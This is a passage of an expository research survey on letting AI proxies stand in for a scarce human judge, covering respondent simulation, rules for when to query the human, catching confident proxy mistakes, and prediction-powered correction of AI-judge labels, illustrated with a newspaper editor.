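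The problem of linked answers has since appeared in practice in survey research. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned language models to simulate people answering questionnaires. The results below are for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on questions about personal values in countries it had not trained on. A result of zero would mean a perfect match with the human data.

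| Training | Error in answers to each question | Error in combinations of answers | Error in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| In sequence, seeing earlier answers | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| Whole questionnaires, reweighted | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

The consistency column uses Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people's answers to related questions rise and fall together. A model trained on single questions matched how many people chose each answer, but its alpha was off by almost 0.5. Showing the model its earlier answers removed most of that error but made it less accurate on individual questions. The last method has one model write complete questionnaires, then changes how often each appears until the answer rates match those of the single-question model. This preserves the links between answers because each questionnaire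 stays whole.

With questionnaires from only 1,000 people, the repair cut the consistency error from 0.406 to 0.066 on topics absent from training. But the method learns how answers go together across a population. To apply it to one editor, the newspaper would need to record her answers to several related questions about the same article, which is also what H′ trains on.

### How well models stand in for particular people

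People don't always give the same answers when they retake a survey, so researchers compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, surveyed them, and repeated the test questions two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, with the person's own material in the prompt. The table below shows accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The last column rescales accuracy so that guessing the most common answer scores 0 and the person's own repeated answers score 100 per cent.

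| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Studies often divide the model's accuracy by the person's self-consistency, which would give the interview-and-survey simulation 92 per cent. By that measure, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent. The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, an advantage the prompted model lacked. A model's accuracy can also exceed the person's self-consistency. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten matches their own earlier answer 82 per cent of the time, while a model that always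 predicts yes is right 90 per cent of the time.

For a scarce teacher, the most useful result may be that the model needed little of the interview. With a random 80 per cent of each transcript removed, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so about 24 minutes of talk kept three-quarters of the improvement over demographic details. But interviews and surveys did not help in economic games with real money. The average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice and 0.21 for people repeating the games. An editor's account of her standards might likewise not predict well what she does at deadline.

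Results are much weaker when the new questions are further from what the person has already answered. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) had collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and put the same questions to models given each person's earlier answers. The models' accuracy, measured by distance from the person's answer, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 with demographic details alone, 0.734 with no personal information, and 0.629 with random answers. On this measure, hundreds of answers per person added almost nothing to demographic details. They helped more in telling people apart, raising the average correlation between model and person from 0.08 with no personal information to 0.20, which is still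 low.

Park and colleagues reproduced one of these failures and largely overcame it. Given only demographic details, their simulation agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person 61 per cent. Given interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. They used a newer model than Peng and colleagues did, and material that was closer to the test. The interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. The two studies do not show how much of the difference in their results comes from the model and how much from the material.

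A stricter test removes whatever most people would have answered and measures how much of each person's stable, question-specific pattern a predictor recovers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) did this with the Twin-2K-500 data. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent of that pattern, while GPT-4.1-mini, working from the person's other answers, recovered 10 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, so current ones may do better. Even so, the newspaper should check whether the editor has already answered a question before asking a model to guess.

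The simulated people also tend to be too consistent, the opposite of the fault in Taylor's example. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average strength of correlation between pairs of questions was 0.12 for real participants, 0.36 for simulations built on demographic details and 0.21 for those built on interviews and surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews similar findings, including simulated philosophers whose views on different questions are too closely correlated. Giving a model its earlier answers may therefore replace one error with its opposite. A proxy that always answered both date questions alike would get the number of dates wrong every time, even though each answer would be right half the time.

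### Judging the stand-in by the outcome

An alternative to checking a stand-in's accuracy answer by answer is to run the whole procedure with and without it and compare the results. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that matching a person's answers is too strict a test, because many differences, such as phrasing, don't affect the outcome, and also too lenient, because small errors can build up over several steps. They call a stand-in representative if it leaves the expected value of the outcome unchanged for the people involved.

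Researchers tried this with groups of three to five people in the UK discussing political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers then replaced participants' criticisms with ones written by language models. These models had been fine-tuned on other people's criticisms and were given the opinion of the participant they replaced. A separate model, trained to predict agreement, estimated that participants would approve of the resulting statement about as much as one based on the real criticisms, whether one person's criticism was replaced or everyone's. Criticisms from models without fine-tuning led to clearly worse statements.

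Replacing one person was an easy test because the drafting model tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so even a poor stand-in for an editor with unusual tastes could pass. When the researchers replaced the whole group, a language model compared the resulting statements, and the larger fine-tuned model did noticeably better than the others. The models predate 2024, and no participant judged the statements written with the stand-ins. Jarrett and colleagues recommend such models for simulation, and say that real people must evaluate whatever the simulations are used to improve.

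## Deciding when to ask the human

If models answer most questions in the editor's place, the newspaper needs a query rule to decide, case by case, which few still go to her. The rule should send her enough cases to catch the proxy's mistakes without using up her week. Christiano's early proposal was to ask her rarely and at random, regardless of how hard the case is. Most later rules send her a case when the evidence so far doesn't settle the answer. Some come with proofs that the rule works if certain assumptions about the editor hold.

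### Answering only when all candidates agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the strictest rule, called KWIK. The proxy starts with a list of candidate models of the right answer. For each case it must either answer to within ε of the truth or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it receives the right answer. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the chance of a failed run must stay below δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay under a limit the designer can calculate in advance.

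With a finite list, and a teacher who always answers the same question the same way, the method is short:

1. Compute every remaining candidate's answer to the new case.
2. If the answers are all the same, give that answer.
3. If they differ, ask, and remove every candidate that was wrong.

Each question removes at least one candidate, so N candidates require at most N − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless another regular, the peacemaker, is present. With ten regulars there are 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 questions to predict the outcome for all 1,024 possible groups of customers. The owner usually needs far fewer, because one evening can rule out many pairs.

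The guarantee holds whatever order the cases come in, even if an adversary picks them. This matters for the newspaper because its writing system changes as it trains, so later summaries won't resemble earlier ones.

This strictness requires many questions, though. Suppose the editor approves one kind of borderline summary only some of the time. To estimate her approval rate to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the proxy needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) questions, which comes to 185. That would use nearly all of her 200-question budget on one kind of summary.

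Some simple standards can take a KWIK proxy many questions to learn, even when the teacher is perfectly consistent. Suppose a summary is acceptable if it has every feature on a list that only she knows, drawn from 40 possible features. A proxy that is allowed to guess can answer "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure and learn the list after at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK proxy has to ask whenever it is unsure, and the number of questions can be on the order of 2^(40/2), or about a million.

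*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the limiting case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite and the penalty for asking a question is finite. Relaxed versions allow a fixed number of wrong answers. At a newspaper, a relaxed version would be better suited to decisions about clumsy wording than to decisions about accusations of crime.

### Acting on the lowest credible probability

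People are seldom as consistent as the simple KWIK method requires. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) allows for a human teacher (the "demonstrator") who chooses between actions with certain probabilities. The imitator gives each candidate model of the teacher a weight that rises when the model predicts the teacher's choices well, and it considers only the models with high weights. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the teacher to choose.

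Suppose action a is writing a summary as prose, action b is using bullet points, and three models are credible:

| | a (prose) | b (bullet points) | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If model 2 is correct, the editor chooses prose in 60 per cent of the cases that reach her. Prose then appears 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 62 per cent of the time, close to her own rate. As long as the correct model is among the three, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than she would.

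The rule also separates two kinds of uncertainty. If all three models gave prose a probability of 0.5, the imitator would choose prose half the time and never ask. The models' predictions about her habits would already match, so another answer would add little. If one model gave prose a probability of 1 and another gave bullet points a probability of 1, the imitator would always ask, as KWIK does.

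A number α sets how many models count as credible. A model counts if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, an α of 0.1 admits the first two models and an α of 0.01 admits all four. A smaller α makes the correct model more likely to be included, but it also leads to more disagreement among the models and so more questions for the human.

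Let w be the weight of the correct model at the start, |A| the number of actions, and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

and that the correct model stays credible for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Because the sum is finite, questions must become rarer, although they need never stop.

The bound is very loose. If there are two actions, with w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the correct model stays credible with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the right-hand side is 4.8 trillion. A question that is certain to be asked adds 1 to the sum, so the imitator could ask about each of the first 4.8 trillion cases without violating the bound. Raising the guaranteed probability from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the bound by a thousand.

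A further theorem bounds the probability of disasters. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the person acting throughout, it stays unlikely with the imitator acting, provided the correct model stays credible. With the figures above, and for a single step, the bound drops below 1 only for events that the person would cause with probability below about 1 in 10^7,300. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and suggest beginning with a run of consecutive questions to raise w.

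The results of their small simulation were much better than the bound. An imitator with about half a million candidate models took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the agent 487 times on average, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

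But the travel agent's true habits were on the list in that simulation, and the theorems also assume that the person's true habits are on the list. Suppose the editor chooses prose only 20 per cent of the time, which matches none of the three models. The imitator still writes prose half the time without asking. The editor's answers gradually shift the weight towards model 3, which is the least wrong. Once model 3 is the only credible model left, the imitator stops asking and keeps writing prose half the time. Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person.

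### When a mistake cannot be undone

A newspaper cannot fully undo a false accusation that readers have already seen. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that face such errors. At each step, every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of the chances for the actions it takes. The agent never sees these chances and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current case. The aim is for the agent to be almost as safe as the mentor over its whole run while asking about a shrinking share of cases.

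In general this is impossible, because small risks add up. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, each between two actions. The cases fall into 10,000 groups, and knowing the safe action in one group doesn't help with the others. A wrong action carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, and at most 1 in 20,000. With 1,000 questions, the agent can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 groups and has to guess in the rest. It will choose wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid one.

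Two conditions make the goal achievable. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes can be put right. (The technical condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with cases that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many patterns of answers the class can produce.) The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar cases, a condition called local generalization:

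|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

Here μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action y in case x, m(x) is the mentor's action, and L is a constant. If the mentor has shown what to do in case x′, copying that action in a nearby case x adds little risk.

The algorithm follows from these two conditions. A standard learning method proposes an action, and the agent finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took that action. If that case is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally so that the standard method keeps learning. The agent makes few mistakes because of the learning method, and the similarity check limits the harm from each. As the number of decisions grows, both the total extra risk and the share of decisions on which the agent asks go to zero.

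Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to do a job well, in a world that never resets. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that the agent could eventually ask about all of them. The newer result allows infinitely many. It also lowers the number of questions, but that number still depends heavily on n, the number of features needed to describe a case. The bounds give these shares after a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms:

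| Features (n) | Share asked, 2024 result | Share asked, 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are worst cases, and real cases may cluster in ways that need fewer questions. But describing a news summary surely takes more than ten features, so the proof alone gives little reason to expect less work for the editor. The proof also requires the agent to measure how similar cases are in the way that matters for safety. For example, the agent would have to treat two summaries that differ only by the word "not" as far apart.

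### Rules for a fixed budget

Practical systems usually begin with the amount of human time available and set the rule to fit. Robotics has a long line of such methods. An influential example is ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built for robots that learn by imitation and can hand control to a person. The robot calls for help in two situations:

- **Novelty:** several copies of the robot's policy, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, propose very different actions.
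- **Risk:** a separate model predicts that the robot will probably fail from here, even though the situation is familiar.

The second trigger, risk, is for bottlenecks, such as lowering a ring over a peg, where the robot has seen the situation before but has little room for error. The supervisor sets a budget, say 1 per cent of steps, and the method chooses each threshold so that 1 per cent of past states exceed it. In the main test, novelty triggered a call at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, so together they triggered almost twice as many calls as the budget specified.

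That test was the ring-and-peg task in simulation. After training, each robot made 100 attempts without help:

| Who or what decided when the person took over | Successes | Handovers per training attempt | Human actions per training attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handovers, only recorded demonstrations | 24 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger (predicted disagreement with the person) | 24 | 3.9 | 20 |
| LazyDAgger (the same, with longer handovers) | 48 | 1.5 | 13 |
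| The person, watching throughout | 57 | 1.5 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.9 | 44 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but kept them working longest, so some of its lead may come from having more human data. The choice of when to ask probably mattered too, since a version without the novelty trigger used 35 human actions per attempt but succeeded only 49 times. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, against 5.1 with the next best methods, and the players found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. Each interruption is a burden on top of the work of answering, so an editor might prefer ten questions in one sitting to ten spread over a day.

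Novelty and risk are both signs that the proxy may be wrong, but neither shows that the person's answer would help. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) derives the best rule for a budget that permits questions in a fraction β of cases. For each case, compare the expected error of the model alone with its expected error once it has the expert's input, and ask only where the reduction is among the largest β. With invented figures for the editor:

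| Question | Proxy's error alone | Error with her answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tone right? | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Is the quotation fair? | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| Is it too long? | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

A system that follows a rule based on uncertainty would ask about the tone, where the proxy is close to guessing. It would do better to ask about the quotation, because her judgements of tone vary so much that one answer gives little information. In practice, a system has to estimate both error columns, and it can learn the second only from cases where she has answered. The theorem also takes the type of answer as given and does not cover how to split a budget between types of label.

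Two papers apply similar ideas to language-model agents. In *When and What to Teach* (2026), an agent that operates websites uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could solve the current failure, and doesn't ask if the teacher couldn't. *SynAct* (2026) collects the decisions that seem to matter most and shows them to the expert together. The expert writes one reusable rule, which the agent applies only when a new failure fits the same pattern. With this method, the editor would read a batch of poor summaries and write one instruction instead of grading each summary separately.

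Letting the model decide when to ask would be simpler, but untrained models do this badly. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), small language models were given a tool for consulting a larger one, but struggled to use it effectively without training. They were first trained to ask about problems they seldom solved alone. The expert in *SynAct*'s experiments was also a language model, so neither study measures how a person copes with the questions.

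### Sending preference pairs to a person or a model

For reward models, the decision is who should compare each pair of outputs. Miranda and colleagues study this routing between people and AI in *Hybrid Preferences*. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, give a method that works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
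3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the label, r(chosen) − r(rejected).
4. It reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, because the reward model clearly favours the other answer. People label the pairs just above these.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the AI labels with the most support, and the process repeats.

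The ranking works because a reward model first learns the patterns that hold across most of its data, and a label that contradicts those patterns is more likely to be a mistake.

On the HH-RLHF dataset, agreement with the human labels rose from 74.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 89.6 per cent when people labelled 6 per cent of the pairs. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent when people labelled 7 per cent. At those rates, the editor's 200 answers would cover a dataset of about 3,000 pairs. The HH-RLHF figure is surprisingly high given how often people disagree with each other about those pairs, so the labels in this test were probably more consistent than fresh human judgements would be.

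Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred their answers to those of a model without preference training:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
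| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selected pairs beat the same number of random ones on both datasets. They also beat full human labelling by two points, a lead that Xu and colleagues attribute to their method removing noisy labels. But an AI judge made these comparisons, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that people would prefer the result.

Choosing the right pairs was not enough. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method reached 87.7 per cent accuracy. Without two of its steps, repeating each human label four times in the training data and leaving out doubtful AI labels, accuracy fell to 75.8 per cent. That was about the same as with no human labels at all (75.7 per cent), because the many AI labels outweighed the few human ones.

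This kind of routing treats "the human" as a single source of labels, so it does not address whose preferences to collect. Careful selection can also fail to help, as it did in one 2026 experiment that chose the most informative samples.

### Confident mistakes

No rule based on uncertainty triggers a question to the human when the proxy is confidently wrong. Since the proxy learns the right answer only from the human's answers, it can go on making the same mistake indefinitely.

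Sometimes this happens because the system settles on one explanation too early. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who repeatedly chooses between three routes and at first takes the middle one, which costs 13. A plausible model fitted to that trip predicts a cost of 14 for each of the others, so the traveller keeps taking the middle route, although the top one actually costs 12. Keeping several candidate models solves this problem. Some models that fit the first trip equally well predict a lower cost for the top route, and this disagreement is a reason to try it.

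Comparing several models doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. If every copy of the proxy has learned to penalise length, as the toy reward model did, they all give a long, accurate summary a low score, and the system doesn't ask the editor. ThriftyDAgger's novelty trigger can fail this way because its copies all learn from the same demonstrations. Its risk trigger helps only if the second model has learned to predict the failure.

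The method of Xu and colleagues can even hide such errors. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer answers, the reward model learns the same preference and strongly agrees with GPT-4o's labels. The mistaken pairs rise to the top of the ranking, where the method treats labels as most reliable. Before the process continues, people check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1 per cent of the data. This check found no serious problem in the tests. However, 0.1 per cent of a 3,000-pair dataset is only three pairs, so the check could catch a judge that is nearly always wrong but not one with a single bias.

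Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2022), in *Online Decision Mediation*, measured how much different remedies help. In one of their simulations, based on data about Alzheimer's disease, a system sees 2,000 patients, each with a diagnosis from an error-prone junior doctor. It can accept the diagnosis, replace it with its own, or pay for a senior doctor's opinion, and it learns only from the senior doctor. The table counts the patients for whom both the junior doctor and the model were wrong and the system did not ask:

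| Rule | Missed questions |
|---|---|
| Ask only when it is the cheapest option for this patient | 333 |
| The same, plus random questions 10% of the time | 265 |
| Random questions, as frequent as those of the last rule | 175 |
| Ask more readily when the answer would teach the model more | 125 |

The last rule, UMPIRE, lowers the threshold for asking a question according to how much the answer should reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters. It estimates this reduction from how much different versions of the model that fit the data disagree, so it too can miss errors where all versions agree. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar therefore suggest keeping a small probability of asking at random.

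A person who watches everything could also catch confident mistakes, but watching takes the time that the query rule is meant to save. Random checks take less time but find rare errors slowly. If the proxy is confidently wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the editor has to check 59 random cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. If it is confidently wrong in 1 per cent, she has to check 299, which is more than her whole budget. At Christiano's rate of 0.001 per cent, she would receive, on average, one of the 100,000 summaries.

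## Correcting proxy labels with a few human labels

Random checks find individual errors slowly, but they measure the proxy's average error well. The newspaper can subtract that average error from the proxy's results. This works well for evaluating the summaries, but much less well for training the system that writes them.

### Subtracting the average error

Suppose the newspaper wants to know what share of its system's summaries the editor would publish. Let H be 1 for a summary she would publish and 0 for one she would reject, and let Ĥ be the proxy's guess. The proxy is a general judge with her rubric in its prompt, so it has used none of her 200 labels.

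The proxy judges 10,000 summaries and accepts 57 per cent. The editor and the proxy both judge another 200, picked at random. She accepts 118 of them (59 per cent) and the proxy accepts 112 (56 per cent). The proxy's rate on these 200 is 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 57 + 3 = 60 per cent.

This method is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. With n summaries that only the proxy has judged and m that both have judged, the estimate is

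(average of Ĥ over the n summaries) − (average of Ĥ − H over the m summaries).

The estimate is unbiased even if the proxy is inaccurate. Let θ be the share of summaries the editor would publish and p the share the proxy would accept. The first average has an expected value of p and the second has an expected value of p − θ, so the expected difference is θ. For example, if the proxy accepted every summary, the first average would be 100 per cent and the second would be the share of the 200 that the editor rejected, so the difference would be the share of the 200 that she accepted.

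The argument depends on the 200 being a random sample of the summaries the newspaper wants to measure. A query rule that sends the editor the doubtful cases would make the proxy look worse than it is, unless the newspaper weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection. The proxy also must not have been trained on these labels, because its errors would be unusually small on cases it has already seen.

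### How much precision the proxy adds

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the PPI estimate as

p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q₀) + θ(1 − q₁) − (θ − p)²]/m,

where q₁ is the share of good summaries that the proxy accepts and q₀ the share of bad ones that it rejects. The first term is the uncertainty in the proxy's average. The second is the uncertainty in the correction, and its numerator measures how much the proxy's errors vary from case to case.

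Take a true rate of 0.6 and a proxy that is right 85 per cent of the time on good and bad summaries alike. Then p = 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.57, and the variance is

0.2451/10,000 + 0.1491/200 = 0.00077.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.028. With the editor's 200 labels alone, the variance would be 0.6 × 0.4/200 = 0.0012 and the standard error 0.035. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so her 200 labels combined with the proxy are as precise as 200 × 0.0012/0.00077, or about 312, of her labels alone. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, which only more human labels can reduce. Using a million proxy labels instead of 10,000 would raise the equivalent number of human labels only to 322.

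A small change to the method gets more out of the same labels. The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the editor's average and moves it part of the way:

(average of H over the m) + λ · [(average of Ĥ over the n) − (average of Ĥ over the m)].

In the example, the proxy accepted 56 per cent of the editor's sample and 57 per cent of the rest, which suggests that her sample was slightly worse than usual. The formula gives the simple correction, 60 per cent, when λ = 1, and ignores the proxy when λ = 0. The best λ here is 0.67, which gives an estimate of 59.7 per cent. This estimate is about as precise as one from 378 labels without the proxy, though the editor supplied only 200. At ten minutes a label, she saves about 30 hours.

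Tuning matters more as the writing system improves. The next table keeps the same proxy, 200 human labels and 10,000 proxy labels, and changes only the share of summaries that the editor would publish:

| Share she would publish | Proxy's uncorrected figure | Human labels' worth, simple correction | Human labels' worth, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 312 | 378 |
| 80% | 71% | 219 | 319 |
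| 95% | 81.5% | 70 | 236 |

When she would publish 95 per cent, her verdicts hardly vary, so 200 of them alone give a precise estimate. The proxy's errors vary much more, and the simple correction adds that noise to the estimate, so the newspaper would do better to ignore the proxy than to use it this way. The uncorrected figures also understate progress, since a real improvement of 35 points shows up as 24.5.

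An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It estimates q₀ and q₁ from the human-labelled cases and solves for the rate that would produce the proxy's figure: θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it is less precise than simple PPI unless the proxy is perfect. In the worked example it would make the 200 labels worth about 178, so the newspaper would again be better off without the proxy. Chen and colleagues also show that a method that models the error rates can match tuned PPI in large samples if it fits θ, q₀ and q₁ together by maximum likelihood. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach and extends it to judges whose error rates differ between kinds of output.

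The gains can vanish when the judge is weak. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they revealed a random 10 per cent of the votes and computed a 90 per cent confidence interval for one chatbot's win rate. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the interval from the uncorrected judge never contained the true rate. Tuned PPI's interval contained it about 90 per cent of the time, as intended, and was 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But applying the usual formula for a proportion to the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone gives a width of only 0.23 to 0.26. So the correction removed the judges' bias but apparently added no precision. Some of these judges were close to guessing. On one pair, GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 64 per cent of the first chatbot's wins and 50 per cent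 of its losses.

### The factor-of-two limit

A better judge helps, but only up to a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that proxy labels can multiply the worth of the human labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human's verdicts and the proxy's. Tuned PPI reaches this limit when proxy labels are unlimited. No other unbiased method can beat it if the verdicts are yes or no, the human labels a random sample, and the method uses no other information about the cases. In the worked example ρ² is 0.48, so the most the newspaper could gain is a factor of 1.92.

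The paper's main theorem is that if a judge agrees with the human at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2.

For example, suppose the editor would publish 90 of every 100 summaries and the proxy agrees with her on 90 of every 100. The proxy is most useful if all ten of its mistakes are rejections of good summaries. The 80 summaries it accepts are then all good, and the 20 it rejects are half good and half bad. The editor's verdict on each rejected summary has the variance of a coin toss, 0.25, so the variance left, averaged over all 100, is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the proxy it was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the gain is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8.

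If both figures are 99 per cent, the same calculation gives 1.98. However accurate the two become together, the proxy makes at least one mistake for every bad summary, so at most half of its rejections are correct.

The theorem does not cover the original worked example, where the proxy is right 85 per cent of the time and the editor would publish only 60 per cent of summaries. When the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the limit rises to 2/ε, or 5.3 here. The proxy falls well short of that because it makes mistakes on good and bad summaries alike. The limit of 2 applies once the editor would publish 85 per cent or more of the summaries. Training tends to lead to this situation, because the writing system improves while a fixed proxy does not.

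In tests with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues usually found gains below 2, even when the judge was the stronger model. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain a little, bringing it slightly above 2 in one more case. Newer models have since replaced both the judges and the models they judge, but the theorem depends on how the two compare.

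A high agreement rate does not guarantee a gain above 1. Suppose the editor publishes 90 per cent of summaries and a judge accepts 90 per cent at random. They agree 82 per cent of the time, but the judge's verdicts carry no information about the editor's decisions, so the gain is exactly 1.

Scoring models against a judge's uncorrected verdicts can reverse their ranking. Suppose several classifiers sort articles into two categories, and each is right on every article the judge gets right and on some the judge gets wrong. If the judge's verdicts are the answer key, a classifier is marked wrong whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so the most accurate classifier gets the lowest score.

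One way around the limit is to choose tasks where judging is much easier than doing. For example, checking that every quotation in a summary appears in the article is much easier than writing the summary. Another is to divide the cases into groups and correct each group separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some groups. Grouping by subject helped little on MMLU, where the gain stayed below 2 in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

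Choosing which cases to give the human may help more, if the question allows it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares an updated model with its predecessor and buys human labels only where their outputs differ, because identical outputs cannot change the comparison. If the newspaper revised the proxy and the two versions disagreed on 500 of 10,000 summaries, the editor could ignore the other 9,500. A learned judge can select the suspicious disagreements for her to label, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. A biased judge would then waste some of the editor's time but could not invalidate the result. This method tests whether the new version is better than the old one, which is easier than measuring how good either is.

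### Why training needs more than an average

Subtracting the average error from the proxy labels does not change what the learner learns. In the example, it raises every summary's score by 3 points, but the learner's training depends only on which summaries score higher than others.

If the proxy underrates long summaries and overrates short ones, the newspaper could start by measuring and correcting the two errors separately. But someone has to think of the right types of summary, and each type needs its own human labels. With 20 types and 10 labels for each, the standard error of every correction would be about 12 points, larger than many of the biases it was meant to remove.

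A common alternative is to put both kinds of labels into one training set. Banerjee and colleagues, discussed earlier, also tested this. The large difference in price makes it awkward to decide how many labels of each kind to use. They put a human comparison at $1.30, based on a 2022 project by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 45,000 samples. A model-made comparison cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, including the text and both answers. About 99 per cent of that was for judging, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. With a single vote, each comparison would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

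For $1,000, a developer could therefore buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 model-made ones about helpfulness. The editor's time costs even more. If she earns $30 an hour, ten minutes costs $5, which would buy about 250 model-made comparisons of summaries.

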